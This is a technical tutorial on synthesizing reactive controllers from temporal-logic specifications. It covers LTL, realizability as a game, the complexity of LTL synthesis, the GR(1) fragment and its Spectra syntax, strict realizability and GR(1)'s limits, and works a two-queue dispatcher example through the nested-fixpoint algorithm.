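# Synthesizing Controllers from Temporal Specifications: GR(1), Its Probabilistic Extensions and the Assurance of Autonomous Systems

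## What does it mean to synthesize a controller from a temporal specification?

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a logical description of how it must behave over time. An engineer specifies the required behaviour, for example that two clients never hold a shared bus at once and that every request eventually gets an answer. An algorithm then returns a controller that meets the specification whatever its environment does, or reports that no such controller exists. The theory draws on logic, automata and infinite games. Engineers have used it for circuits, device drivers, robots and manufacturing plants.

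Model checking is the more familiar use of such a description. The engineer builds the controller first, and a program then searches all the behaviours that the controller can produce for one that breaks the specification. This became an industrial technique, especially among hardware makers, but it comes late in the process. Vardi (2018), in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, reports critics' complaint that by the time anyone verifies a design, engineers have already put a good deal of money and effort into it, and verification becomes part of debugging.

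In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (2006), Amir Pnueli asked why we should verify a program if it can be made correct by construction. He also noted that "Checking is easier than computing." For example, squaring y to see whether the result equals x takes less work than finding the square root of x. Recent work with language models uses this difference in difficulty. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), large reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) propose a circuit, and a model checker tests it and feeds its findings back. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) points out that a conventional synthesis tool needs no such test in principle, because its method guarantees a correct result.

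### A dispatcher with two queues

A reactive system reads inputs and produces outputs without end. *Reactive Synthesis* (Piterman, 2022) lists operating systems, drivers, processors and car controllers as examples. Such a system has no final result to inspect, so its correctness has to be a property of the whole infinite sequence of inputs and outputs.

For example, a dispatcher might send jobs from two queues to one server. At each time step, the environment (everything the dispatcher does not control) sets the input u to true if the server is up and false if it is down. The dispatcher sees u and then sets its output c to 1 or 2, the number of the queue whose job it sends. The server does the job only if it is up at that step. Neither queue may starve, so the dispatcher must choose each one infinitely often when the server is up.

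### Linear temporal logic

Engineers write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced for programs in 1977. LTL adds operators for time to Boolean logic, which combines propositions such as u with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies). A formula is true or false at each step of an infinite sequence. The sequence satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first step.

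| Formula | True at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the next step | ¬u ∧ X u: the server is down now and up at the next step |
| p U q ("until") | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | (c=1) U u: the dispatcher picks queue 1 until the server is up |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step | F u: the server is up at some point |
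| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step | G(¬u → c=1): whenever the server is down, the dispatcher picks queue 1 |
| GF p | p is true infinitely often | GF u: the server is up again and again, for ever |

X and U suffice, since F p abbreviates "true U p" and G p abbreviates ¬F¬p. GF p means that at every step, p holds then or at some later step, so p holds infinitely often. The formula doesn't limit how long each wait can be. If u means that a server is up, a server that is up for one step in a million satisfies GF u, and so does a server whose outages grow longer each time.

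In this notation, the dispatcher has two *guarantees*, GF(u ∧ c=1) and GF(u ∧ c=2), which are properties that the controller must ensure. An *assumption*, such as GF u, is a property that the specification takes the environment to have. The specification is an implication, so all the guarantees must hold if all the assumptions hold.

In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) also separate safety from liveness. A sequence that violates a safety property does so within finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair the violation. G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) is a safety property for an arbiter, a circuit that grants a shared bus to one client at a time, because a single step with both grants on violates it. Any finite beginning can be extended to satisfy a liveness property. GF(u ∧ c=1) is a liveness property, so no finite log of the dispatcher's decisions is enough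 to refute it. Some formulas, such as (c=1) U u, mix the two. This one fails at once if the dispatcher picks queue 2 while the server is still down, but it also fails, at no particular step, if the dispatcher picks queue 1 for ever and the server never comes up.

### Satisfiable is not enough

In the early 1980s several researchers, including Allen Emerson and Pierre Wolper, reduced synthesis to satisfiability, the question of whether at least one infinite sequence makes the formula true. If such a sequence existed, they extracted a program from it. The dispatcher's two guarantees are satisfiable, since both hold when the server is up at every step and c alternates between 1 and 2.

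That sequence fixes both u and c, but the dispatcher doesn't control u. Tripakis explains in slides for a university course that for satisfiability we may choose both inputs and outputs, while a controller has to work for all input sequences. A specification is *realizable* if some controller can meet it whatever the environment does. G(c=1) is realizable because a dispatcher can meet it by never picking queue 2. G u is satisfiable but unrealizable because only the environment sets u. Pnueli observed that programs derived from a satisfying sequence are acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully.

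Specifications can be unrealizable for reasons that are easy to miss when writing them. One of Piterman's examples requires the output to be on at the first step if and only if the input is on at that step or a later one. Every input sequence has a correct output, but choosing it can require knowing future inputs, and a controller must be causal, meaning its output at step n can depend only on inputs up to step n. Another of his examples requires the output to be off whenever the input is on, and to come on at some later step each time the input is on. If the input stays on forever, no output sequence can meet both requirements, so knowing the future would not help.

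Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* uses a coffee machine as an example. The machine must start brewing when someone presses the start button and keep brewing for the next two cycles. It must also stop brewing, immediately and permanently, when someone presses the power-off button. Each requirement looks sensible alone, but the machine cannot satisfy both if a user presses start and then power-off.

Without an assumption about the environment, the dispatcher's specification is unrealizable. If the server goes down at the start and stays down forever, u ∧ c=1 and u ∧ c=2 are false at every step, whatever the dispatcher picks, so both guarantees fail.

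Adding GF u repairs it. The specification becomes

GF u → (GF(u ∧ c=1) ∧ GF(u ∧ c=2)),

and a simple controller meets it: whenever the server is up, pick the queue that did not get the last turn on a working server. If the server is up infinitely often, each queue gets infinitely many turns. If it is not, the environment has broken the assumption and the specification is true regardless. The controller needs one bit of memory. A dispatcher whose choice depended on the present value of u alone would pick the same queue every time the server was up, and the other queue would starve.

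Pnueli ran into the same gap, a missing obligation on the environment, with an arbiter for two clients. His algorithm reported the specification unrealizable because nothing required a client to release the resource after receiving it, so one client could hold it forever while the other waited.

### Synthesis as a game

A controller must respond to every input, then to every input that follows, and so on without end, so its task is a game against the environment. In each round of the dispatcher's game, the environment picks u and then the controller picks c. The controller wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move from what has happened so far. A strategy for the controller is winning if following it satisfies the specification whatever the environment picks. A winning strategy for the controller is therefore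 a correct controller. Treating the environment as an opponent covers all input sequences at once, and does not assume that servers fail deliberately.

A strategy may depend on the entire past, which grows without limit, and a circuit cannot store that. But Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* explains that in games that come from LTL, the winner always has a strategy with finite memory, so a finite-state machine can carry it out. The machine's states are the contents of the memory. The alternating dispatcher has two, "queue 1 went last" and "queue 2 went last". If the controller has no winning strategy, the environment has one, called a counterstrategy. For the dispatcher without its assumption, the counterstrategy is to keep the server down.

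The order of moves is part of the synthesis problem because it can determine whether a controller exists. Bloem and colleagues let the environment move first in each round, while Finkbeiner's synthesis game lets the system move first. Consider G(o ↔ i), which requires an output o to copy an input i at the same step. A controller can guarantee this if it sees the input before it moves, but not if it moves first.

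A controller that wins the game is guaranteed only to satisfy the formula. Finkbeiner specifies a two-client arbiter with mutual exclusion and the two rules G(r1 → F g1) and G(r2 → F g2), so that every request r eventually gets a grant g. He draws a five-state machine that answers each request with a later grant, then notes that a much simpler machine is just as correct. The simpler machine ignores the requests and gives the grant to each client in turn, which is allowed because the formulas do not forbid grants that nobody requested.

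### From Church to Pnueli and Rosner

The synthesis problem is to decide, given the inputs and outputs of a circuit and a logical specification of its behaviour, whether a circuit can meet the specification, and to construct one if so. The logician Alonzo Church posed it in 1957 according to Finkbeiner and Vardi, or in 1965 according to Pnueli and Piterman. The specification language of the time, the monadic second-order logic of one successor (S1S), has explicit variables for points in time and for sets of such points.

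Two solutions appeared in 1969. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber treated the problem as an infinite game between the circuit and its environment. Michael Rabin represented an implementation as an infinite tree that branches at every step on the possible inputs and is labeled at each node with the system's output. A tree automaton can recognize the trees that satisfy the specification, and the specification is realizable if and only if the automaton accepts at least one tree. Piterman regards the two methods as effectively the same, and they are still the methods in use.

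Both settled that an algorithm exists, but not how much computation it needs. The algorithm turns an S1S formula into an automaton by working up from the formula's smallest parts, and each negation can make the automaton exponentially larger. Nested negations can therefore produce a tower of exponentials, and no tower of fixed height bounds the automaton's size for all formulas. Finkbeiner recounts that Larry Stockmeyer, in his 1974 thesis, called any attempt at an efficient algorithm "foredoomed".

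LTL greatly reduced the complexity of synthesis. In the late 1980s Pnueli and Roni Rosner returned to Church's problem, using LTL as the specification language and, unlike the satisfiability approach, allowing the environment to do anything. They proved that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. It can be solved in time doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, roughly $2^{2^n}$, and no algorithm can avoid growth of that order in the worst case. LTL satisfiability is only PSPACE-complete, which means it can be decided using memory polynomial in the length of the formula. Model checking is also easier than synthesis. *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* (Vardi, 2025) gives its running time as $m \cdot 2^{O(n)}$ for a program of size m and a formula of size n, which is only singly exponential in n.

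### Where the two exponentials come from

The standard method begins by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if some run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Each state of the automaton stands for a set of subformulas that the rest of the sequence must satisfy. A formula with n subformulas has $2^n$ such sets, which is the first exponential increase in size.

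The automaton is nondeterministic, so it can have several runs on the same input. For FG u ("from some point on, the server is always up"), the runs differ in their guess about when that point has come. This is harmless in model checking, where the checker builds the automaton for the *negated* specification, combines it with the finished controller and searches for any run that the automaton accepts. The search covers every possible guess, so it finds an accepting run if one exists.

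In a game, someone has to make the guess during play, before the later inputs are known. Suppose the server can fail at most once, and for only one step. Then FG u is true of every possible play, but a player who must announce when no more outages will follow has no safe time to do so. If the player makes the announcement before any outage, the environment can still cause one. If the player waits for the outage, it may never come, and the player will never make the announcement. More generally, Piterman notes that a system that resolves the guesses has to find a choice that fits all possible futures.

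Determinization solves this by constructing an equivalent automaton whose next state is always fixed by its current state and input. The new automaton has to keep track of all the runs the old one could have taken, together with some of their history. Shmuel Safra's 1988 construction turns m states into $m^{O(m)}$, and here m is already exponential in the formula's length n. *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) gives the combined bound as $2^{n \cdot O(2^n)}$. With the constants left out, n = 10 gives 1,024 states after the translation and $1024^{1024}$ after determinization, a number with more than 3,000 digits. No construction can avoid this growth in general, because for some formulas even the smallest deterministic automaton has a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) uses a family of such formulas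 to prove another lower bound. After determinization, the algorithm still has to solve a game played on the automaton.

According to Bloem and colleagues, Pnueli and Rosner's theorem gave synthesis a reputation for being "hopelessly intractable", and many practitioners never tried it on a system of any size. Pnueli thought the theorem had held back research for a long time.

However, the theorem concerns the worst formulas of each length, which are not necessarily the ones engineers write. On the 1,585 LTL specifications from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, *SemML 2.0* (2026) found that every tool in its comparison solved 924 in under ten seconds, while none could solve 128 others within 30 minutes. The competition's winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297, according to *Natural Synthesis*. These totals show that "hopelessly" was too strong, at least for today's tools, but they are a poor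 guide to whether synthesis will succeed for a particular design, because the specifications vary enormously in difficulty.

Those tools did not exist in 2006, and progress then came from restricting the formulas. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham had shown in 1989 that a controller for a specification of the form G p can be computed in linear time. In 2006 Pnueli, Nir Piterman and Yaniv Sa'ar presented a much larger fragment, General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), in which "infinitely often" assumptions imply "infinitely often" guarantees. The dispatcher's specification already has this form. The engineer writes the parts of a GR(1) specification deterministically from the start, so the algorithm skips both the translation and the determinization, and the work it does grows with the square of the number of states. The number of states can still double with each Boolean variable the engineer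 adds.

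## What can and cannot be written in GR(1)?

A GR(1) specification has three parts for each side of the game. An initial condition restricts the first step, a transition rule relates every step to the next one, and a list of recurrence conditions gives Boolean formulas that must hold infinitely often. The environment's parts are the assumptions and the controller's parts are the guarantees. Bloem and colleagues join the two lists of recurrence conditions in one implication, which accounts for the "1" in the name:

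(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn).

Each part may mention only certain variables:

| Part | In an assumption | In a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | inputs | inputs and outputs |
| Transition rule | current inputs and outputs, next inputs | current and next inputs and outputs |
| Recurrence condition | current inputs and outputs | current inputs and outputs |

The dispatcher's specification has only recurrence conditions, so its initial conditions and transition rules are "true". An engineer who knew more about the server could add transition rules to the assumptions about the environment, such as ¬u → X u if no outage lasts longer than one step, or (u ∧ c=2) → X u if the server never fails straight after a job from queue 2. The second rule can mention the output c because c already has its value when the environment makes its next move.

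An assumption may not constrain the controller's *next* output, because the environment moves first in each round. Suppose the assumption were X u ↔ X(c=1), so that the server is up exactly when the dispatcher picks queue 1. The dispatcher could observe u and then pick whichever queue makes the assumption false. The environment would violate its assumption whatever it did, and the dispatcher would no longer have to meet its guarantees. The restriction prevents this by fixing the set of permitted inputs before the environment moves. A side that has no legal move loses.

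An engineer can often write an assumption about the environment as a condition that holds either at every step or infinitely often, and the second version assumes less. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) discuss a bus arbiter that must not grant anything while a third party has locked it. The original specification assumes that the arbiter is never locked. Assuming only that it is unlocked infinitely often is enough to keep all four of the specification's guarantees.

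Several tools offer a language for writing such specifications. In Spectra, which Maoz and Ringert (2019), in *Spectra*, designed for GR(1) synthesis, the dispatcher takes six lines:

```
spec Dispatcher
env boolean u;
sys {Q1, Q2} c;
asm alwEv u;
gar alwEv (u & c = Q1);
gar alwEv (u & c = Q2);
```

In Spectra, the keywords `env` and `sys` show who controls a variable, `asm` and `gar` mark assumptions and guarantees, and `alwEv` ("always eventually") stands for GF. Initial conditions begin with `ini` and transition rules with `trans`. Other GR(1) languages write G for a transition rule, which Maoz and Ringert avoided because it usually doesn't mean the same as G in LTL. Spectra also has bounded integers, named abbreviations and a library of ready-made patterns, all of which it translates into the basic form.

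### Requirements that need memory

A transition rule can refer only to the current step and the next, and a recurrence condition only to the current step. Bloem and colleagues can still specify a lift in the basic form. The environment's rule keeps a call button on until the lift reaches that floor, and then turns it off. The controller's rule lets the lift move at most one floor per step and forbids it to go up when no button is on. To make the lift answer every call from floor j, they require GF(bj → fj), which means that infinitely often either button j is off or the lift is at floor j. An unanswered button stays on, so bj → fj can hold again only once the lift arrives. A last condition requires that infinitely often the lift is at the first floor or some button is on, so with no calls the lift has to go down and park.

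In this example, the button itself remembers the request. If a request lasts only one step, the specification needs memory of its own. This is the case for the arbiter's rule about requests and grants, G(r → F g), which is called a response property. It is not in GR(1) form, but a formula about the past can replace it. The operator S ("since") looks backwards: p S q is true if q held now or at some earlier step and p has held at every step after that. A request is then *pending* when

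¬g S (r ∧ ¬g)

is true, meaning that a request came without a grant and no grant has followed. G(r → F g) is equivalent to GF ¬pending. Only a grant ends a pending request, so if "pending" is false again and again, no request waits for ever. Conversely, if every request gets a grant, then "pending" becomes false again after each one.

A single added variable can keep track of this. It starts with the value of r ∧ ¬g, and the transition rule

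X pending ↔ (X ¬g ∧ (pending ∨ X r))

updates it: a request is pending at the next step if no grant comes then and either a request was already pending or a new one arrives. For the dispatcher, r could mean that a job joins queue 1, and g would be u ∧ c=1. If a job joins at step 3 and the server does it at step 6, "pending" is true at steps 3, 4 and 5. Unlike GF(u ∧ c=1), this guarantee lets the dispatcher neglect queue 1 once it is empty.

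Bloem and colleagues always give the controller the variable that tracks a past formula, even if the formula comes from an assumption, because the variable's next value can depend on the next output. This gives the controller no extra freedom, since the rule fixes the variable's value at every step. Past formulas can also shorten a rule that spans too many steps. For example, G((a ∧ X b) → X X c) spans three steps, but with Y for "at the previous step", it becomes G((Y a ∧ b) → X c).

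The same method works for any property that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize. The engineer adds variables for the automaton's current state. The automaton's starting state gives an initial condition, its transitions give a transition rule, and its accepting states give a recurrence condition. Maoz and Ringert (2015), in *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, use a Lego forklift as an example. The forklift has to leave the station between lifting cargo and dropping it. The automaton has three states:

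- *normal*, where it starts;
- *lifted*, which it enters when the forklift lifts cargo at a station and leaves when the forklift drives away;
- *error*, which it enters if the forklift drops the cargo before leaving, and never leaves again.

The recurrence condition GF ¬error enforces a safety property, because one visit to the error state violates it permanently. Two Boolean variables can encode the three states.

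Engineers can also write such trackers by hand, and Spectra calls these monitors. Maoz and Ringert added one to the forklift after a synthesized controller made the robot try to lift cargo when it was already loaded, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. The specification had not forbidden this. The monitor records whether the forklift is loaded, and a new guarantee forbids the forklift to lift when loaded or to drop when empty.

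### How much of ordinary practice fits

In 1999 Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a catalogue of 55 LTL patterns common in industrial specifications, such as "p occurs between q and r". Maoz and Ringert tried to translate each one into a deterministic Büchi automaton and succeeded for 52. None of the automata has more than eight states, so each use of a pattern adds at most three Boolean variables. They also translated the negations of 41 patterns. The translation can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, but it runs only once per pattern, because engineers fill in the same template each time.

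They checked every template against its original formula with a model checker and found errors in three of the 110 translations (55 patterns and their negations). A bug in one of the tools they had used caused all three errors, so they redid those translations with a different tool.

For the three remaining patterns, no deterministic Büchi automaton exists. Dwyer and colleagues had found one of them once among 555 examples and the other two never. The one they did find requires that, after q, s comes before p. Its formula is

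G ¬q ∨ F(q ∧ (¬p W s)),

where W ("weak until") is like U except that s may never come. The difficulty comes from how the formula treats repeated occurrences of q. It does not require the right order after the *first* q, only after some q. If q keeps recurring and s never comes, the formula reduces to FG ¬p, and no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize a property of that form. An engineer who means the first q can write ¬q W (q ∧ (¬p W s)) instead. This is a safety property and fits easily.

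The figure of 52 out of 55 is good evidence that GR(1) isn't too narrow for everyday requirements. However, Maoz and Ringert point out that the patterns come from specifications for model checking, and engineers may need different ones for synthesis. The figure also doesn't measure the total computation that synthesis requires. If a specification uses ten patterns and each adds three Boolean variables, the 30 extra variables could multiply the number of states by about a billion.

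### Strict realizability

So far, the initial conditions and transition rules have served as rules of the game, and the implication has covered only the recurrence conditions. Bloem and colleagues show that a faulty specification can look realizable when a single implication covers everything, requiring the controller to meet all its guarantees if the environment meets all its assumptions.

In this example, x is an input and y is an output. The environment must keep x true and make x equal to y infinitely often. The controller must make y copy x and make y false infinitely often.

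Under the plain implication, a controller can win by always setting y to the opposite of x. It breaks its copying rule at every step, but it also keeps x from ever equaling y, which makes one of the assumptions false. This makes the implication true, so the specification counts as realizable.

GR(1) uses a stricter reading, called *strict realizability*. The controller has to obey its own rules for as long as the environment has obeyed the environment's. Write θe and ρe for the environment's initial condition and transition rule, and θs and ρs for the controller's. With H for "at every step so far", the strict reading is

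(θe → θs) ∧ (θe → G(H ρe → ρs)) ∧ ((θe ∧ G ρe) → φ),

where φ is the implication between the recurrence conditions. The three parts deal with the first step, the transition rules and the recurrence conditions, in that order.

In the example, an environment that keeps x true now forces the controller to keep y true as well. The two are then equal infinitely often, so all the assumptions hold, but the requirement that y be false infinitely often fails, and no controller can meet the specification. This answer is more useful because the specification is wrong. It requires y to copy x and also to be false infinitely often, which is impossible when x stays true.

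Another of their examples, which they credit to O. Maler, requires both sides to do something impossible. At every step, the environment must increase x and the controller must increase y, but x has only ten possible values and y has only five. The plain implication is realizable because the environment will eventually fail, but the strict reading is unrealizable because the controller fails first. If x has five values and y has ten, both readings are realizable.

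Any controller that meets the strict reading also meets the plain implication, but the reverse is false. An engineer who wants the plain implication can still use GR(1). Bloem and colleagues remove the rules from the game and add two variables, which record whether each side has kept its initial condition and transition rule so far. The recurrence conditions then require these variables to be true infinitely often. Since a variable stays false once it becomes false, it can be true infinitely often only if its side never broke the rules. Maoz and Ringert use this construction for their pattern translation, while Spectra uses the strict reading.

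The strict reading stops a controller from winning by breaking its own rules first, but the controller can still use legal moves to prevent a recurrence assumption from holding.

### What lies outside

Suppose the dispatcher has an output called ready, which must come on after some finite start-up period and then stay on for ever. The requirement is FG ready. Ehlers (2010), in *Generalised Rabin(1) synthesis*, uses a requirement of this kind to illustrate the limits of GR(1). On its own, it does fit:

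GF ¬ready → GF false.

Since "false" can never hold, the controller can win only by making the left side fail, which means that ready is off only finitely often.

The trouble begins when the dispatcher also has to serve queue 1. Adding that guarantee gives

GF ¬ready → (GF false ∧ GF(u ∧ c=1)).

Once ready stays on, the left side of the implication is false and the implication is true, so the dispatcher may ignore queue 1 forever. GR(1) provides only one implication, and this encoding already uses it.

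No GR(1) encoding of FG q ∧ GF p exists if p and q can vary independently. According to *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011), any GR(1) condition is equivalent to a single implication GF a → GF b, where a and b can refer to the state of a deterministic automaton. Suppose a deterministic automaton with such a condition recognized FG q ∧ GF p.

1. Take a loop through the automaton on which q always holds and p never does. The automaton must reject a run that repeats this loop for ever, so the loop includes a state with a but none with b.
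2. Extend the loop so that p holds at some step and q still holds throughout. The automaton must accept this run. The loop still includes a, so it must now include b.
3. Extend the loop again with a step where q is false. It still includes b, so the automaton accepts. But q is now false infinitely often, so it should have rejected.

An engineer can often specify a slightly stronger property instead. The dispatcher could have an extra output, k, that must stay on once it comes on. The specification would require ready to be on whenever k is on, and add GF k to the guarantees. The dispatcher must then turn k on at some point to mark the end of its start-up, and keep ready on from then on. This works well when the property depends only on the controller. If it depends on the environment, there may be no safe time to turn k on, as with the server that can fail at most once.

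An engineer can often avoid FG in assumptions. A dispatcher that works when the server is up infinitely often also works when the server eventually stays up forever, so the engineer can assume GF u instead of FG u as long as the specification remains realizable.

GR(1) also excludes several independent implications, which are known as Streett conditions. Suppose each queue had its own server, with inputs u1 and u2 to show which servers are up. A reasonable requirement would be

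(GF u1 → GF(u1 ∧ c=1)) ∧ (GF u2 → GF(u2 ∧ c=2)),

so that each queue gets service if its own server keeps coming back. GR(1) can only pool the assumptions:

(GF u1 ∧ GF u2) → (GF(u1 ∧ c=1) ∧ GF(u2 ∧ c=2)).

If server 2 fails permanently, the pooled assumption is false and the dispatcher no longer has to serve queue 1, even if server 1 works perfectly. Bloem and colleagues argue that most reactive systems don't need such conditions, which they consider necessary only for built-in synchronization mechanisms such as semaphores. The two-server example suggests that these conditions can also matter when parts of a system fail independently.

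Ehlers extended GR(1) so that each assumption or guarantee can be any property that a deterministic automaton can check with one condition of the form FG p ∧ GF q. A specification can then include "ready for ever after start-up" alongside other guarantees. The algorithm solves a parity game, in which states carry numbers called colours and the winner depends on the highest colour that recurs. Five colours are enough, compared with three for GR(1). Some properties need two or more such conditions, as each implication in the two-server example does. Ehlers proved that, unless P = NP, handling these properties with any fixed number of colours requires more than polynomial growth in the automaton.

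An engineer with even one requirement outside GR(1) used to have to switch to a tool for full LTL, which was often much slower. In *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*, Ehlers and Khalimov (2024) try to make this loss of speed gradual. They keep the transition rules separate, as in GR(1), but accept any LTL property as the liveness part. Only the liveness part then needs to be translated into a deterministic automaton, which is computationally demanding. Their solver was roughly ten times faster than the standard method based on parity games, and it remained efficient when only a few requirements lay outside GR(1). It decides whether a specification is realizable, but they left extracting a compact controller to future work.

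## How does the GR(1) algorithm compute a controller?

The GR(1) algorithm first finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the controller has a winning strategy, and stores the smaller sets it builds along the way. It then uses the stored sets to choose the controller's moves. A state is one assignment of values to all the inputs and outputs, so the dispatcher has four states: (up,1), (up,2), (down,1) and (down,2). Each gives the server's condition and the queue that the dispatcher picked. The specification is realizable if the controller can answer every permitted first input with a permitted first output that puts the game in the winning region.

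The algorithm searches for this region backwards, from the states that the controller needs to reach to the states from which it can force a visit to them.

### One step backwards

For a set S of states, the *controllable predecessor* cox(S) contains every state from which the controller can force the game into S in one step. A state s belongs to cox(S) if, for every input the environment may choose next, some permitted output leads into S:

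$$\mathrm{cox}(S) = \{\, s \mid \forall x'\,[\rho_e(s,x') \rightarrow \exists y'\,(\rho_s(s,x',y') \wedge (x',y') \in S)]\,\}$$

Here x′ and y′ are the next inputs and outputs, and ρe and ρs are the transition rules of the environment and the controller. "Every input" comes before "some output" because the environment moves first. Rare inputs count as much as frequent ones, unlike in games with random moves.

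The definition also covers states where a player has no legal move. If the environment has no legal move at s, then s is in cox(S) for every S, even the empty set. If the controller has no legal response to some permitted input at s, then s is not in cox(S) for any S.

The dispatcher's specification has no transition rules, so cox(S) is always either all four states or empty. It is all four states if S contains at least one "up" state and at least one "down" state, because the controller can then get into S whatever the server does. Otherwise it is empty, because the environment can choose a value of u that is missing from S. For example, cox({(up,1)}) is empty because the server might go down.

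A transition rule can change this. Suppose no outage lasts longer than one step, so that ¬u → X u. The server then has to come up from a "down" state, and the controller can pick queue 1 when it does, so cox({(up,1)}) is the set of the two "down" states.

### Repeating the step

Piterman introduces the algorithm through simpler games, which need only repeated use of cox. To keep a condition true at every step, the controller has to stay among the states that satisfy it. The algorithm starts with all of these states, discards any outside cox of the current set, and repeats until the set stops changing. For G(c=1), it starts with (up,1) and (down,1). Their cox is all four states, so it keeps both. For G u, it starts with (up,1) and (up,2). Their cox is empty, so it discards both, and the specification is unrealizable.

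To reach a condition once, the algorithm starts with the states that satisfy it and keeps adding the states in cox of the current set.

Both calculations stop at a *fixpoint*, a set that another pass leaves unchanged. The calculation that starts with every state and removes some reaches the greatest fixpoint, written ν, and the one that starts with none and adds some reaches the least fixpoint, written μ. With N states, either calculation changes the set at most N times, because every pass except the last removes or adds at least one state.

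A condition q that must hold infinitely often requires both kinds of fixpoint. Let Z be the set of states that might still be winning, initially every state. The algorithm computes the set Y of states from which the controller can reach a q-state and then step back into Z. This is a least fixpoint, because the controller must reach a q-state after finitely many steps. The algorithm then replaces Z with Y and computes Y again. When Z stops shrinking, the controller can reach a q-state from any state in Z, return to Z and reach a q-state again. If there are several such conditions, the algorithm takes them in turn.

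### Three nested fixpoints

GR(1) also has assumptions p1, …, pm, which excuse the controller from its guarantees q1, …, qn if one of them eventually stays false. A third fixpoint handles these:

$$\nu Z.\ \bigcap_{j=1}^{n}\ \mu Y.\ \bigcup_{i=1}^{m}\ \nu X.\ \big[(q_j \cap \mathrm{cox}(Z)) \cup \mathrm{cox}(Y) \cup (\neg p_i \cap \mathrm{cox}(X))\big]$$

In this formula, qj and ¬pi stand for the sets of states where those conditions hold.

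The innermost fixpoint, X, handles waiting. At a state in X, the controller has reached its current goal qj, can get closer to it, or can stay in X while pi is false. X is a greatest fixpoint because the waiting may go on forever. If it does, pi holds only finitely often and the controller wins. This is true whether the controller or the environment keeps pi false, so the controller can win by using legal moves to defeat an assumption.

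Y handles progress towards qj. Each pass adds states from which the controller can reach the Y of the previous pass, possibly after waiting. Z ensures that after reaching qj the controller can go on to the next guarantee, and so on forever.

The algorithm needs a separate X for each assumption. Suppose a specification assumes that each of two servers is up infinitely often, and server 1 is up only at odd steps and server 2 only at even steps. Both assumptions hold, but one server is down at every step, so a controller that was allowed to wait whenever *some* server was down could wait forever. The controller therefore has to wait on one particular assumption, and only while that assumption is false.

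Bloem and colleagues print a short Java program for the calculation. In outline, it does this:

```
Z := all states
repeat until Z stops changing:
    for each guarantee j:
        Y := no states;  r := 1
        repeat until Y stops changing:
            start := (q_j and cox(Z)) or cox(Y)
            Y := no states
            for each assumption i:
                X := Z
                repeat until X stops changing:
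                    X := start or (not p_i and cox(X))
                store X as X[j][r][i]
                Y := Y or X
            store Y as Y[j][r];  r := r + 1
        Z := Y
```

The program takes two shortcuts that don't change the answer. It starts each X from Z instead of from all states, since states outside Z are already known to be losing. It also updates Z after processing each guarantee, rather than after processing all of them.

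### Solving the dispatcher's game

The dispatcher has one assumption, u, and two guarantees, u ∧ c=1 and u ∧ c=2. Only (up,1) satisfies its first guarantee. The program starts with Z as all four states and goes through these passes:

| Pass | States in "start" | Waiting states that X adds | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | (up,1) | (down,1), (down,2) | (up,1), (down,1), (down,2) |
| r = 2 | all four | none | all four |
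| r = 3 | all four | none | all four, so Y has stopped changing |

In the first pass, (up,1) is in "start" because it satisfies the guarantee and the controller can go anywhere in Z from there. X begins with all four states and loses (up,2), where the server is up and the controller has picked the wrong queue. The two "down" states stay because the controller can wait there and pick queue 1 as soon as the server returns.

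The first Y therefore contains both "up" and "down" states, so its cox is all four states. This adds (up,2) on the second pass. After (up,2), the controller picks queue 1 if the server stays up and waits if the server goes down.

The second guarantee works the same way with the queues exchanged. Z never shrinks, so every state wins and the specification is realizable.

Without GF u, no state wins. With no assumption to break, the controller can't win by waiting, so X adds nothing to "start". The first Y is {(up,1)}. Its cox is empty because the environment can take the server down, so Y stops growing and becomes the new Z. For the second guarantee, (up,2) belongs in "start" only if the controller can step from it into Z, which now contains only (up,1). The environment can prevent this too, so Z becomes empty.

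The specification would also be realizable if we replaced GF u with the rule that no outage lasts longer than one step. The first Y is again {(up,1)}, but the second adds the two "down" states, and the third adds (up,2). Here r − 1 is a limit on the number of steps to the goal: one from a "down" state and two from (up,2).

GF u gives no such limit, but when there is only one assumption, the controller still reaches its goal after at most r − 1 steps *at which the assumption holds*. The dispatcher can use at most one step of working server time on queue 2 while trying to serve queue 1.

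### From stored sets to moves

The controller has a counter that holds the number j of the guarantee it is pursuing, starting with 1. At each step, it uses the sets from the last pass of Z to make one of three moves:

- **Switch goal.** If the current state satisfies qj, move to any state in the winning region and pursue the next guarantee. After the last guarantee, go back to the first.
- **Get closer.** If the current state first appears in Y[j][r], with r greater than 1, move to a state in an earlier Y, if the next input permits it.
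- **Wait.** If the current state first appears in X[j][r][i] and pi is false, move to any state in X[j][r][i].

If pi is true at a state that first appears in X[j][r][i], the controller can't wait there. But such a state is in X only because it was in "start", so the controller has either reached its goal or can get closer to it.

We can show that this strategy wins by labelling each state with the pair (r, i) of the first X that contains it, with pairs ordered by r and then by i. Getting closer to the goal lowers r, and waiting lowers the pair or leaves it unchanged. The pair can't fall for ever, so a controller that never reached its goal would end up waiting permanently with the same (r, i). It waits there only while pi is false, so the assumption GF pi would fail. If all the assumptions hold, the controller must therefore reach its goal, then the next one, and so on for ever.

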